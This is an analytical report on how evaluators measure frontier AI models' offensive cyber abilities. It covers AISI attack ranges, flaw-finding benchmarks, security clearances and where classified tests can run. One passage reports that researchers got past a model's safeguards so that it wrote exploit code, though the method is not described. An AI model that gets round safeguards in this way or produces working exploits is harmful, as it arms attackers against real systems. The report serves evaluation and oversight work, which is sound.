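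Evaluators without access to classified knowledge still have almost no way to measure how much a correct answer would help an attacker. OpenAI's second-highest cyber level, "High", includes models that automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws, but the people who know best which flaws those are work in secret. A model can reach the highest level, "Critical", by meeting either of two conditions. One is developing working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, which OpenAI can test by running the exploits. The other requires novel attack strategies, and running an attack can't show whether its strategy is new.

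OpenAI said it was reporting the two V8 flaws that Astra had found to the software's maintainers. It knew that both could be exploited, but the test could not show whether an intelligence service was already using them. If one was, the model would have given that service nothing new, but it would still have given a criminal group two flaws that the group could not otherwise have used.

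## Unclassified tests that stand in for secret ones

OpenAI could confirm Astra's browser attacks without a classified answer key because it could watch them work. All execution tests rely on this kind of direct check. A proxy test instead predicts how the model would do on secret material, and only someone who knows that material can check the prediction.

### Attacking a practice network

In an execution test, an evaluator builds a target and hides something in it, usually a random string called a flag, that a model can get only by breaking in. She connects the model to a harness, software that passes the model's commands to an attacking machine and returns the output. She gives the model a goal and a limit on commands or tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. If the flag appears in the output, the attack worked, so nobody has to judge the model's explanation. She repeats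 the test because a model may succeed in one run and fail in the next.

A test designer at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which often tests frontier models before release, described the trade-offs in a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. Capture-the-flag puzzles are easy to grade automatically, and times from human competitions provide a baseline. But players publish their solutions, so a model may have seen them in training.

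Most of these puzzles cover one or two skills. To test whether a model could carry out a whole attack, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network on which a full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

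A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten runs. That version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and 26% to 88% for six.

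Results also depend on which version of a model the evaluator tests. Some early comparisons found Mythos Preview no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes part of the confusion to benchmarks run on an early version that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to outside users.

Both ranges were easy targets because they had no defenders, the models started with access to the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI therefore built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has three separate groups of Windows systems, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The model has to obtain a stored form of one administrator's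 password, and AISI did not deliberately build in a route to it.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models solved it the first time AISI used the test. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run except one that ended early because of an unrelated fault, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

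| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Help Net Security gives no human time for comparison.

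For an evaluator without access to secrets, Zero Energy's most useful feature is that it has no intended attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found attack paths that AISI had not intentionally placed there. No answer key was needed to discover these paths, or the two extra flaws that Astra found in OpenAI's browser test. A failure is harder to interpret because nobody knows how many routes exist. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, for example, turned out not to show that the network was secure.

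AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). As with OpenAI's lower bounds, this is a reasonable description of the models' skill at the task, but not of how well they would do against a real company. A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems from the start, although without login credentials. AISI had also turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attack.

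AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. That requires a different kind of experiment, such as the one in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), which AISI commissioned to find out how access to AI affects people below expert level.

### Searching for flaws that nobody has reported

A model can get through a network by using known weaknesses, so ranges don't necessarily test whether it can find new ones. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report from the US consulting firm Booz Allen, includes a more direct test. Models had to find flaws in compiled programs, where they could see the code a machine runs but not the more readable source code that programmers wrote. In the easy version, Booz Allen planted flaws in a small section of code. In the hard version, models had to find new flaws in a large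 section.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that every model scored near the ceiling on the version with a planted flaw. All nine frontier models scored zero on the other version, which used a genuine unreported flaw in a large, widely deployed type of program library. One of them analysed the right component and judged it safe. But the same paragraph of Booz Allen's report says that Anthropic's frontier models did spot the flaw, and that Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. The report doesn't reconcile these statements, so the zeros are weak evidence that the models could not find the flaw.

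Booz Allen must have known about the flaw to tell that models had missed it, so the question will go out of date once the flaw becomes public. The Next Web reports no human baseline, so it is unclear whether an expert would have found the flaw in the same time.

Booz Allen's separate test of attacks on a network shows how much a low score can depend on the harness. The firm gave models no supporting tools, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 on the overall index, against 80 for Mythos. Once paired with an attack harness, Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos. Booz Allen sells a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, so its more alarming conclusions warrant some caution, and an addendum has since revised some of the rankings. Still, an evaluator who relied on the score of 13 would have badly underestimated what Sonnet 5 could do with a harness.

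Evaluators can also have models search real systems. In a two-week exercise, AISI had several models look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform, and it fixed several real problems they found. AISI could confirm the models' findings because it owned the system.

### Testing an attack stage by stage

A result for a whole attack may not show which parts are hard for a model. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), divides attacks into seven standard stages, from gathering information about the target to stealing data or doing damage. The team drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks and chose a set of common attack types (the paper counts seven but lists six). For each type, they looked for the stages that took human attackers the most time,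 effort or specialised knowledge, because a model that made those stages easier would change the danger most.

They worked with outside organisations to write 50 new challenges for these stages, so that a model could not have seen the solutions in training. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, allowed up to 30 commands per attempt, solved 12 challenges: both trivial ones, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. However, a table in the paper lists one hard challenge as solved in 10% of attempts.

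The model solved 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection and covering tracks, but only about 6% of those about exploiting flaws. These scores are out of date because current models are far stronger, but the gap between them is a reason not to use one publicly tested skill to predict another.

Some of the detection challenges also serve as a small experiment on how much a hidden fact helps an attacker. The model searched a file system unnoticed in 50% of attempts when it could see how a simple detection method worked, and in 5% when it could not. For encrypting files, the rates were 44% and 10%. Against Wazuh, an open-source detection product, the model succeeded in 10% of attempts whether or not it could see the method. The model made about 25 attempts per challenge on average, so the lowest rates probably reflect only one or two successes each. Even so, how much such information helps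 may vary widely between attacks.

Rodriguez and colleagues could measure this because they controlled the hidden information. An evaluator without classified access cannot give a model a secret technique and measure how much its results improve. The choice of stages is similarly limited because it was based on attacks that Google and other companies had already observed.

### Questions that leave out the sensitive step

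*Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (Anthony Barrett and co-authors, May 2024) proposes a way to calibrate proxy tests. It suggests combining inexpensive public benchmarks with closed red-teaming, which costs more but can cover sensitive details.

An unclassified benchmark contains questions about a dangerous subject but leaves out the steps that would help an attacker. If an attack required a good understanding of how devices install updates, plus one unpublished trick, the questions could cover updates and omit the trick. Anyone could read the questions, and a computer could grade the answers. Experts who know the sensitive details would question the same models in private and rate how useful the models' help was.

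Researchers would run both tests on a range of models and calculate the correlation between the scores. A correlation of 1 means the red-team score rises in a straight line with the benchmark score, and 0 means the two scores have no linear relationship. Barrett and co-authors expected a substantial correlation. If they were right, developers could run the benchmark often while building a model and reserve the closed red-teaming for models with high scores.

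The correlation a developer needs depends on what they want to conclude. Suppose that scores on both tests follow a bell curve across models, and that a model is dangerous if its red-team score is at least one standard deviation above average. About 16% of models are then dangerous. If a new model gets exactly the average score on the benchmark, the chance that it is dangerous equals the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 1/√(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation. That is 12% if *r* is 0.5, 8% if it is 0.7, and 1% if it is 0.9. A correlation of 0.7, which many fields would consider strong, only halves the risk of wrongly clearing the model. It might be good enough for deciding which models to red-team first. To clear models on the benchmark alone, a developer would want a correlation above 0.9.

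Showing that scores on an unclassified test track scores on a secret one would take many models. If researchers tested ten models and measured a correlation of 0.9, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.98. With thirty models, the range would be 0.80 to 0.95. The real uncertainty would be wider in both cases, because models from the same developer often share data and training methods, so they aren't independent.

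A high correlation may also come from mixing weak models with strong ones. Larger models tend to be better at everything, so almost any two tests would correlate across a wide enough range of models. The benchmark needs to separate the strongest models from one another. Booz Allen's planted flaws could not have done this, because every model did about equally well on them.

The paper is early work that proposed the comparison but did not carry it out. Developers have since adopted both halves of the method, but they mostly use the results as separate pieces of evidence. The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2026 that current best practice was to judge danger levels from several evaluations together, since a single one is unlikely to be conclusive. It said that the right combination of evidence remained unclear, and that how test performance translates into risk was an open question.

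### Whether public skill predicts secret skill

Even a well-calibrated benchmark would predict only what the red team could measure. If the experts knew sensitive but unclassified details, a high correlation would show that public questions predict skill at those details. Extending the result to secret techniques also assumes that models with more skill at public techniques have more skill at secret ones. To check that assumption, an evaluator with a security clearance would have to give the same models a public test and a secret one.

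Performance on unclassified tests is likely to have some connection to performance on secret ones, because an agency's hackers and a model both have to read unfamiliar code, form theories about it and test them. A model that improves at this will probably find more flaws of every kind, including some that an agency is hiding. Public trends are consistent with this. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from software-engineering results by METR, a research non-profit. Hacking and ordinary programming skills had therefore been growing at similar rates, although this doesn't show that the same models are strong at both.

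The correlation between public and secret scores should be much weaker for secrets that a model has to know rather than work out. Whether a model knows the layout of a ministry's network depends on what its training data contained. A developer that removed leaked documents from the data might lower a model's secret score without changing its public one, and a developer that added a new leak might raise only the secret score. A correlation measured on last year's models might therefore not hold for this year's.

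Models can also improve abruptly in ways that easier tests don't show. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI said that the Astra models ran their own experiments and devised new techniques, which it had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. A rise of a few points on a public benchmark could easily hide a change like this, and some secret techniques may depend on one.

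No government or company appears to have published a comparison of the same models' scores on public and classified tests, which would show whether one predicts the other. The NSA could make this comparison with its classified benchmark. Until someone does, a developer that uses public scores to predict performance on classified tests is relying on a plausible guess, which is better for finding software flaws than for knowing facts about particular targets.

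### When every strong model passes

GPT-4.5's poor results on public hacking challenges gave some reassurance about secret techniques too. Strong models now get high scores on many public tests, and those scores give no such reassurance.

David Slater, a co-founder of Armadin, which sells AI red-teaming, said his company had concluded by the last quarter of 2025 that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated", according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. Slater has a commercial interest in better tests, and some private benchmarks were not yet saturated. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks in spring 2026.

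But AISI's tests had become saturated too. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in its main suite on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI kept the cap partly because success rates without it were so high that AISI could no longer calculate how long a task the models could manage. The same soon happened to ExploitBench, which AISI and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, used in July 2026 to compare the Chinese model Kimi K3 with others (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it.

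A model's near-perfect score on short tasks is little help in predicting how it would do in a long attack, where small differences in reliability can matter a great deal. Suppose one model completes 90% of individual steps and another completes 99%, a difference that may look small on a short test. If an attack has 32 independent steps and allows no retries, the weaker model will finish it about 3% of the time (0.9³²) and the stronger one about 72% (0.99³²). These figures exaggerate the gap, because real models can retry and their steps aren't independent.

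Saturation also reduces the money saved by Barrett's method, which uses the benchmark to identify models that don't need closed red-teaming. Once every strong model scores near the top, they all need closed red-teaming, so the benchmark no longer saves money on the models that pose the greatest danger.

Evaluators can respond by building harder tests faster. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes an AI system that joins practice environments containing one flaw each into larger networks, then checks that an attack on the whole network works. The paper reports 1,148 such networks and finds that models were much better at breaking into the first machine than at continuing through several. These networks give evaluators more room to measure progress, but they recombine available flaws and don't add the ones a government has kept secret.

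Another option is to add defenders to the tests who can notice an attack and respond. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends this because capture-the-flag puzzles may be close to saturation, and ranges without defenders may soon follow. It warns that tests with defenders are much more complex and expensive. Their realism would also be limited by how realistic the defenders are.

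## Cleared evaluators: how people get access and what it costs them

To find out whether public test scores predict classified ones, someone has to read the classified questions. In the United States, that person needs a sponsor, a clearance, a task that requires those particular secrets, and usually admission to at least one compartment. Getting this access takes most of a year for someone at a private company, and the rules exclude many of the people who understand AI models best.

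### From sponsor to secret

A university tester cannot apply for a clearance on her own. A government agency, or a company that does classified work for one, has to sponsor her and confirm that her job requires access. The company needs its own approval, called a facility clearance, and an agency or an already approved contractor has to propose it for specific work. Officials also check whether foreign owners could influence the company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most US background investigations, aims to vet companies within 14 days in 90% of cases. Even if it meets this target, a small non-profit that tests models without a government contract has no obvious way to get access.

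Once the tester has a sponsor, she fills in a long questionnaire and gives her fingerprints. Investigators check records and interview her family, friends, neighbours and colleagues. An official called an adjudicator then weighs the findings against national guidelines on matters such as foreign contacts and drug use. LawAI, a legal think tank, reported in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) that agencies apply these guidelines unevenly. Some tolerate almost no past drug use, while others may overlook it after several years.

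A favourable decision only makes her eligible for access. Agencies keep much of their intelligence in separate compartments as sensitive compartmented information (SCI), and she needs another review and approval to see it. Special access programmes have their own lists of approved people. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), from the body that oversees US vetting, counts eligible Department of War personnel who have access separately from those who don't.

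Suppose the tester now has a Top Secret clearance with SCI access, and an agency asks her to grade a model's answers about backup software. She needs to know the correct answers, but not what other flaws the agency holds or which targets it uses them against, so the agency has no reason to tell her those things. She can grade the answers, but she may be little better than an outside evaluator at noticing a missing question or judging how much an answer would help an attacker. An agency has the most reason to withhold the techniques it values most, so those may be the least likely to appear even in a classified test.

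### How long it takes

ClearanceJobs (2026), a trade news site, reported DCSA's latest averages for defence companies' staff who are seeking a clearance for the first time:

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Decision | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

The decision takes longer than the investigation at both clearance levels, so hiring more investigators would reduce only the shorter part of the wait. Admission to compartments can add to the wait. LawAI estimated that a Top Secret clearance with SCI access takes at least six months and often closer to a year or more.

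New models come out faster than clearances are granted. If a company had submitted a tester's clearance application in April 2026, when AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview, it could have expected a Top Secret decision around December. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which had solved AISI's hardest range.

Government-wide figures look better. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives an average of 148 days from start to finish in January to March 2026 for the level that includes Top Secret, down from 220 days in the summer of 2025 but still above the 75-day target. These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases and, as ClearanceJobs pointed out, mix company staff with a very large number of military recruits. The council now counts every case for the investigation stage, which raised that stage's Top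 Secret average for April to June from 67 days to 82.

None of these numbers is reliable to the day. For that quarter, the council's main report gives 67 days for the fastest 90% of Top Secret investigations, while its supplement gives 60 for what appears to be the same measure. *DCSA Processing Times*, a post on a recruitment site, says that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sampled 42 official timeliness statistics and found 36 inaccurate. GAO itself reported that agencies missed their goals for nearly every phase of the process, and that the average wait for a first Top Secret clearance grew between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

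### What a cleared evaluator gives up

The evaluator's nondisclosure agreement binds her for life unless the government releases her in writing. For SCI she also signs Form 4414, which requires her to submit any text that contains or purports to contain SCI, or that describes related activities, for pre-publication review before she shows it to anyone without access. The requirement expressly includes fiction. The reviewing agency has up to 30 working days to respond. Agencies such as the CIA impose similar duties on their own staff.

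US courts have enforced these agreements strictly. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book because he had not submitted it for review, even though the government had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), a federal appeals court rejected a challenge from five former officials, who argued that the review rules were too vague and gave reviewers too much discretion.

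For an AI tester, the restrictions can easily extend beyond the secrets. Suppose she has published for years on how models find flaws in backup software and then learns of a secret flaw in one such program. Her next paper may seem to draw on that flaw, even if she would have written the same thing without knowing about it. She may have to submit the paper for review, wait, and cut passages without being able to tell her co-authors why. She also has to read the secret material in an approved secure room, and she can't discuss a puzzling result with the colleague at the next desk, which is how researchers often find their mistakes.

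A cleared evaluator can tell the agency that its test is badly designed, but the agency has a large say in how much of her criticism anyone else reads. It can also end her job by withdrawing her access. Reviewers are supposed to remove only what is classified, and most may well do so, but outsiders can't tell whether a criticism was removed because it was classified or because it embarrassed the agency. Outside evaluators aren't fully independent either, since they usually rely on the developer for early access to a model, but they can publish their doubts about a government test.

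LawAI also found financial obstacles for AI experts who enter government temporarily. Many hold shares or options in their employers, which can create conflicts of interest under federal law, and few would want to sell them for a few weeks' service. Some restrictions continue after they leave government. MIT's lawyers advise staff that if they work substantially on a matter as temporary government employees, they cannot work on the same matter back at the university, although LawAI suggested that this reading may be too cautious.

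### Who cannot get a clearance

Generally, only US citizens can hold a clearance. Agencies can grant non-citizens limited access in special cases, but only up to the Secret level and not to intelligence information, which probably includes most of the techniques a classified cyber test would cover.

The citizenship requirement excludes many AI specialists, though the available figures don't show how many. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in an older study that more than half of the US AI workforce was born abroad. Some of them have since become citizens, so the ineligible share must be lower. The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, cites an estimate that 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields at American universities come from abroad, and most of them are presumably not citizens yet.

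The proportion can be even higher at the top of the field. When Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, unveiled the company's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers. All were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Even those who are citizens could face a long inquiry into their foreign contacts.

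No developer appears to have published the share of its staff who could get a clearance. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 219 beneficiaries approved for H-1B visas, which are temporary visas for skilled workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That count excludes permanent residents and people on other visas, and it may include people who have since left the company.

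### The June 2026 order on foreign nationals

Nationality can also determine who may work with an AI model even when nothing about the model is classified. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It gave a small group of security partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026).

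US export law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and it switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note on Mondaq, calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

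Officials acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter contained no specific details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The company later tested other models and said that all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the fault, but its claim is specific enough for others to check.

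*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies in late June. The government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The settlement applied only to those two models, so the government could impose the same restriction on another one. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US developers from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of Executive Order 14409, according to reporting that Just Security cites.

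Just Security also argues that a cyber evaluation can release export-controlled information to whoever runs it. If so, a foreign tester could need a licence for some unclassified tests too, depending on what the model outputs.

### When the engineers cannot see the fault

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives some idea of how many people need to know the details of a fault to repair it. Anthropic staff reviewed the Amazon report, checked whether other models could do the same thing, and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. They found that it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anyone who does this work has to see the technique or examples of it. No government or developer appears to have published how many staff would need clearances to receive and act on classified findings. A company would probably need at least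 a handful of engineers, plus the managers who decide whether to release the model.

Suppose instead that the fault is classified, and that the developer has two cleared executives but no cleared engineers. A government test finds that the model knows about the fault in the backup program. The executives can perhaps tell the engineers to block more questions about backup software, but they can't explain why or provide examples. The engineers have to guess how widely to block, and they will probably block too much. Even though Anthropic had the full details, its new classifier stopped more harmless coding requests than the old one. The block may also give the secret away, since users who notice that a model suddenly refuses every question about one product will wonder what is wrong with that product.

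The agency could test each attempted fix itself and tell the engineers only whether it worked. This protects the secret but could be very slow. If each attempt has an independent one-in-five chance of success, the engineers will need five attempts on average, and each one takes cleared testers' time.

Clearing a few engineers would help, but they would still have to put the fix into a public product. If they trained a classifier on secret examples, a persistent user might be able to infer those examples from what it refuses. The government might therefore forbid the most precise fix even when cleared engineers could make it.

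### Bringing in more AI specialists

LawAI wrote about emergencies, in which agencies would need outside experts within days or weeks, but most of its findings also apply to testing. It concluded that most of the necessary AI expertise is outside the government, and that even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months. Its most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps, whose members would get clearances in advance, keep their ordinary jobs, and join the government for short periods when needed.

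Clearing more testers in advance is probably worth the money. LawAI put the typical cost of a first Top Secret clearance at a little over $5,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier model. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from June 2026, directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to offer AI companies help that may include personnel vetting. But more clearances wouldn't help non-citizens, and they would put more of the field's experts under pre-publication review. A contractor whose access has been inactive for more than 24 months needs a new clearance, so reservists would have to do some classified work regularly.

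Short-term access is quicker but less dependable. An interim clearance lets someone start after an initial check and can save several months, according to experts LawAI consulted, but some agencies restrict interim holders so heavily that they can do little useful work. Preliminary decisions to let people start a job took an average of 24 days in April to June 2026 at the level that includes Top Secret, but permission to start doesn't necessarily include permission to read the secret files. An agency could also give an already cleared tester access to one technique for one week, but the duties she took on would last for life.

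Pairing cleared experts with uncleared AI specialists avoids most of this delay. The cleared expert chooses the secret questions and grades the answers. The specialist uses only public tasks to build the harness and learn how to get the model's best performance. Sonnet 5's improvement with a harness in Booz Allen's tests suggests that her contribution could be large. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised that its technical staff would work alongside government evaluators, but it did not say whether they would have clearances.

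The arrangement works less well when the model fails a secret task, because the specialist can't read the record of the attempt. The cleared expert can tell her that the model stopped after its third command, but a more useful hint might reveal the technique. Livermore's committee answered its physicists only in writing for much the same reason. Without more detail, the specialist may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the ability or the harness is badly configured, so the test will tend to underestimate what the model can do.

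Pairing is still the best of these options to start with, because it can use non-citizens' skills and leaves the specialists free to discuss their methods in public. It suits execution tests better than knowledge tests, where most of the work is choosing questions and grading answers. It also needs at least a few people who understand AI models and are cleared to read the secret transcripts, so agencies would have to start clearing some specialists well before the tests. Federally funded research centres such as MITRE, which LawAI lists among those with AI security expertise, would be a sensible place to find them.

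## Where a classified test can be run

Even a fully cleared team needs a computer that is allowed to hold both the classified questions and the model. An ordinary company server isn't allowed to, because the government hasn't approved it to store classified information, and most of the people who run it have no clearance. The developer also doesn't want an unreleased model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to leave its own machines. Anyone with a copy can run the model, or retrain it to drop its safeguards, without the developer's permission.

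Official advice supports the developer's caution, so an agency that asks for a copy of the weights is asking for an exception to that advice. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, advises developers to allow only indirect access to weights, so that people can send the model requests but can't copy it. It also suggests encryption, approval by more than one person, and "air-gapped" machines with no connection to other networks, according to ai-era.pages.dev's *NIST SP 800-218A*, a summary of the document.

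Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not resolve the conflict. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A model is covered if its cyber ability passes a classified threshold. The order requires protection for confidentiality and intellectual property but has no rule about where the model runs. The White House settled the details in August 2026 but had not published them the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026), named after the NSA's deputy director, mentions both a company-hosted service and a copy in a government-controlled environment.

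The table compares these two arrangements with a third, in which the company builds a cleared area on its own premises.

| | Government classified cloud | Cleared area at the company | Company's ordinary service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see questions and answers | Cleared evaluators and officials | Cleared evaluators and the company's cleared staff | Evaluators, company staff and the company's monitoring software |
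| Who holds the logs | The government | The company, under government rules | The company |
| Where the weights are | In a copy outside the company's control | In a copy on the company's premises | Where they were before |
| What happens if an answer is classified | Usually nothing, because the machine may hold it | Usually nothing, for the same reason | Secret information is on an unapproved machine |

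### Copying the model into a classified cloud

US intelligence agencies run most of their classified AI models on cloud networks that Amazon Web Services operates, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a republished New York Times report. These networks use data centres physically separate from Amazon's commercial ones and never connect to the public internet. To test a model there, the developer must hand over a copy of the weights for cleared staff to load. The NNSA tested Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment, so the arrangement can work. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also support classified testing.

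This arrangement protects the government's secrets best but gives the developer's secrets the least protection. Edwards noted that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. These versions are more useful to testers but also more dangerous if stolen.

The developer also can't easily check what else the agency does with its copy. The NSA is both a tester and a customer. Defense One (2026) reported in May that the agency was testing Mythos and in August, citing The New York Times, that it was using versions of the model experimentally to test defences. Anthropic and the government were negotiating a classified contract that would bar the NSA from using the model on Americans' data. Such a contract can limit what the agency may do, but if the logs are classified, most of the company's staff can't read them to check whether the agency has complied.

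Asking a model questions doesn't change its weights, so a test need not leave secrets in the model. Training it on classified material does change them, and the new weights could contain secrets. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to train copies of models on secret material in approved data centres, where company staff would be allowed only rarely and only with clearances. Even a copy that was only tested is unlikely to be returned, because officials generally treat anything stored on a classified machine as classified until someone has reviewed it. The developer would do better to ask the agency to destroy the copy.

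### The cost of approved computing

The main obstacle to classified testing in the spring of 2026 was a shortage of suitable chips. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which uses a lot of power and requires liquid cooling. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the classified clouds had too few of these chips, which made it harder for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies to test or use the models. Mythos could also run on the previous generation of chips. Partly for this reason, the White House let the NSA keep using an Anthropic model even though the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain threat. An agency could therefore end up testing the model its hardware could run, even if another model was more dangerous.

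The White House approved a secret $9 billion request for chips and the buildings to house them, according to unnamed current and former officials, but Congress still had to agree. The administration was also moving $800 million from other uses to buy computing capacity sooner. These sums were for intelligence agencies' AI work generally, including sifting intercepted communications, so they don't show what model testing costs. Cloud companies can't simply convert a commercial data centre to classified use, so money doesn't solve the problem quickly. Some agencies have built smaller facilities of their own. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, has a chip cluster for trying out AI models, as reported in Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says* (2026).

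A shortage of chips matters more when the government has only 30 days with a model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours. At that pace, twelve runs would take nearly eight days one after another. A company with enough chips can do all twelve at once and finish in about a day. An agency that can do only one run at a time would finish fewer than four sets of twelve in the 30 days, even if it spent no time loading the model, fixing the harness or repeating failed runs.

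### A cleared area at the company

The developer could instead set aside part of a building, with the government approving the locks, alarms, computers and people allowed inside. Cleared evaluators would bring the questions to the model. The weights would stay on the developer's premises, but the approved computers can't connect to its ordinary network, so the developer would still have to copy the weights onto them. It would also have to supply enough chips, power and cooling to run a frontier model, so the work would be similar to building a small data centre.

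The company's cleared engineers can correct a badly configured harness on the spot. They also don't have to move a new version of the model nearly as far as they would to get it into a government cloud. The company's other engineers still can't see the questions, answers or logs, so a classified fault is as hard to fix as before. The company probably can't return storage drives to commercial use once they have held secret questions, and will eventually have to destroy them.

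For the government, the main drawback of testing in developers' cleared areas is that it has to send its secrets to each company. Testing five developers' models this way means sending the test questions to five companies, any of which could leak them, whereas in a classified cloud all five sets of weights go to one place. An agency would probably hold back its most valuable techniques, which are the ones it most needs to test for.

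A company could also build a cleared room that contains only screens and keyboards, connected by an encrypted line to a government cloud. This would save the cost of the chips and let cleared engineers help with the test, but the model's weights would still have to leave the company.

### Sending sanitised questions

The quickest arrangement is to leave the model where it is. A cleared evaluator rewrites her questions to remove everything classified and sends them to the company's ordinary service. She gets the latest version of the model, with all its tools, and doesn't have to wait for chips to run it on.

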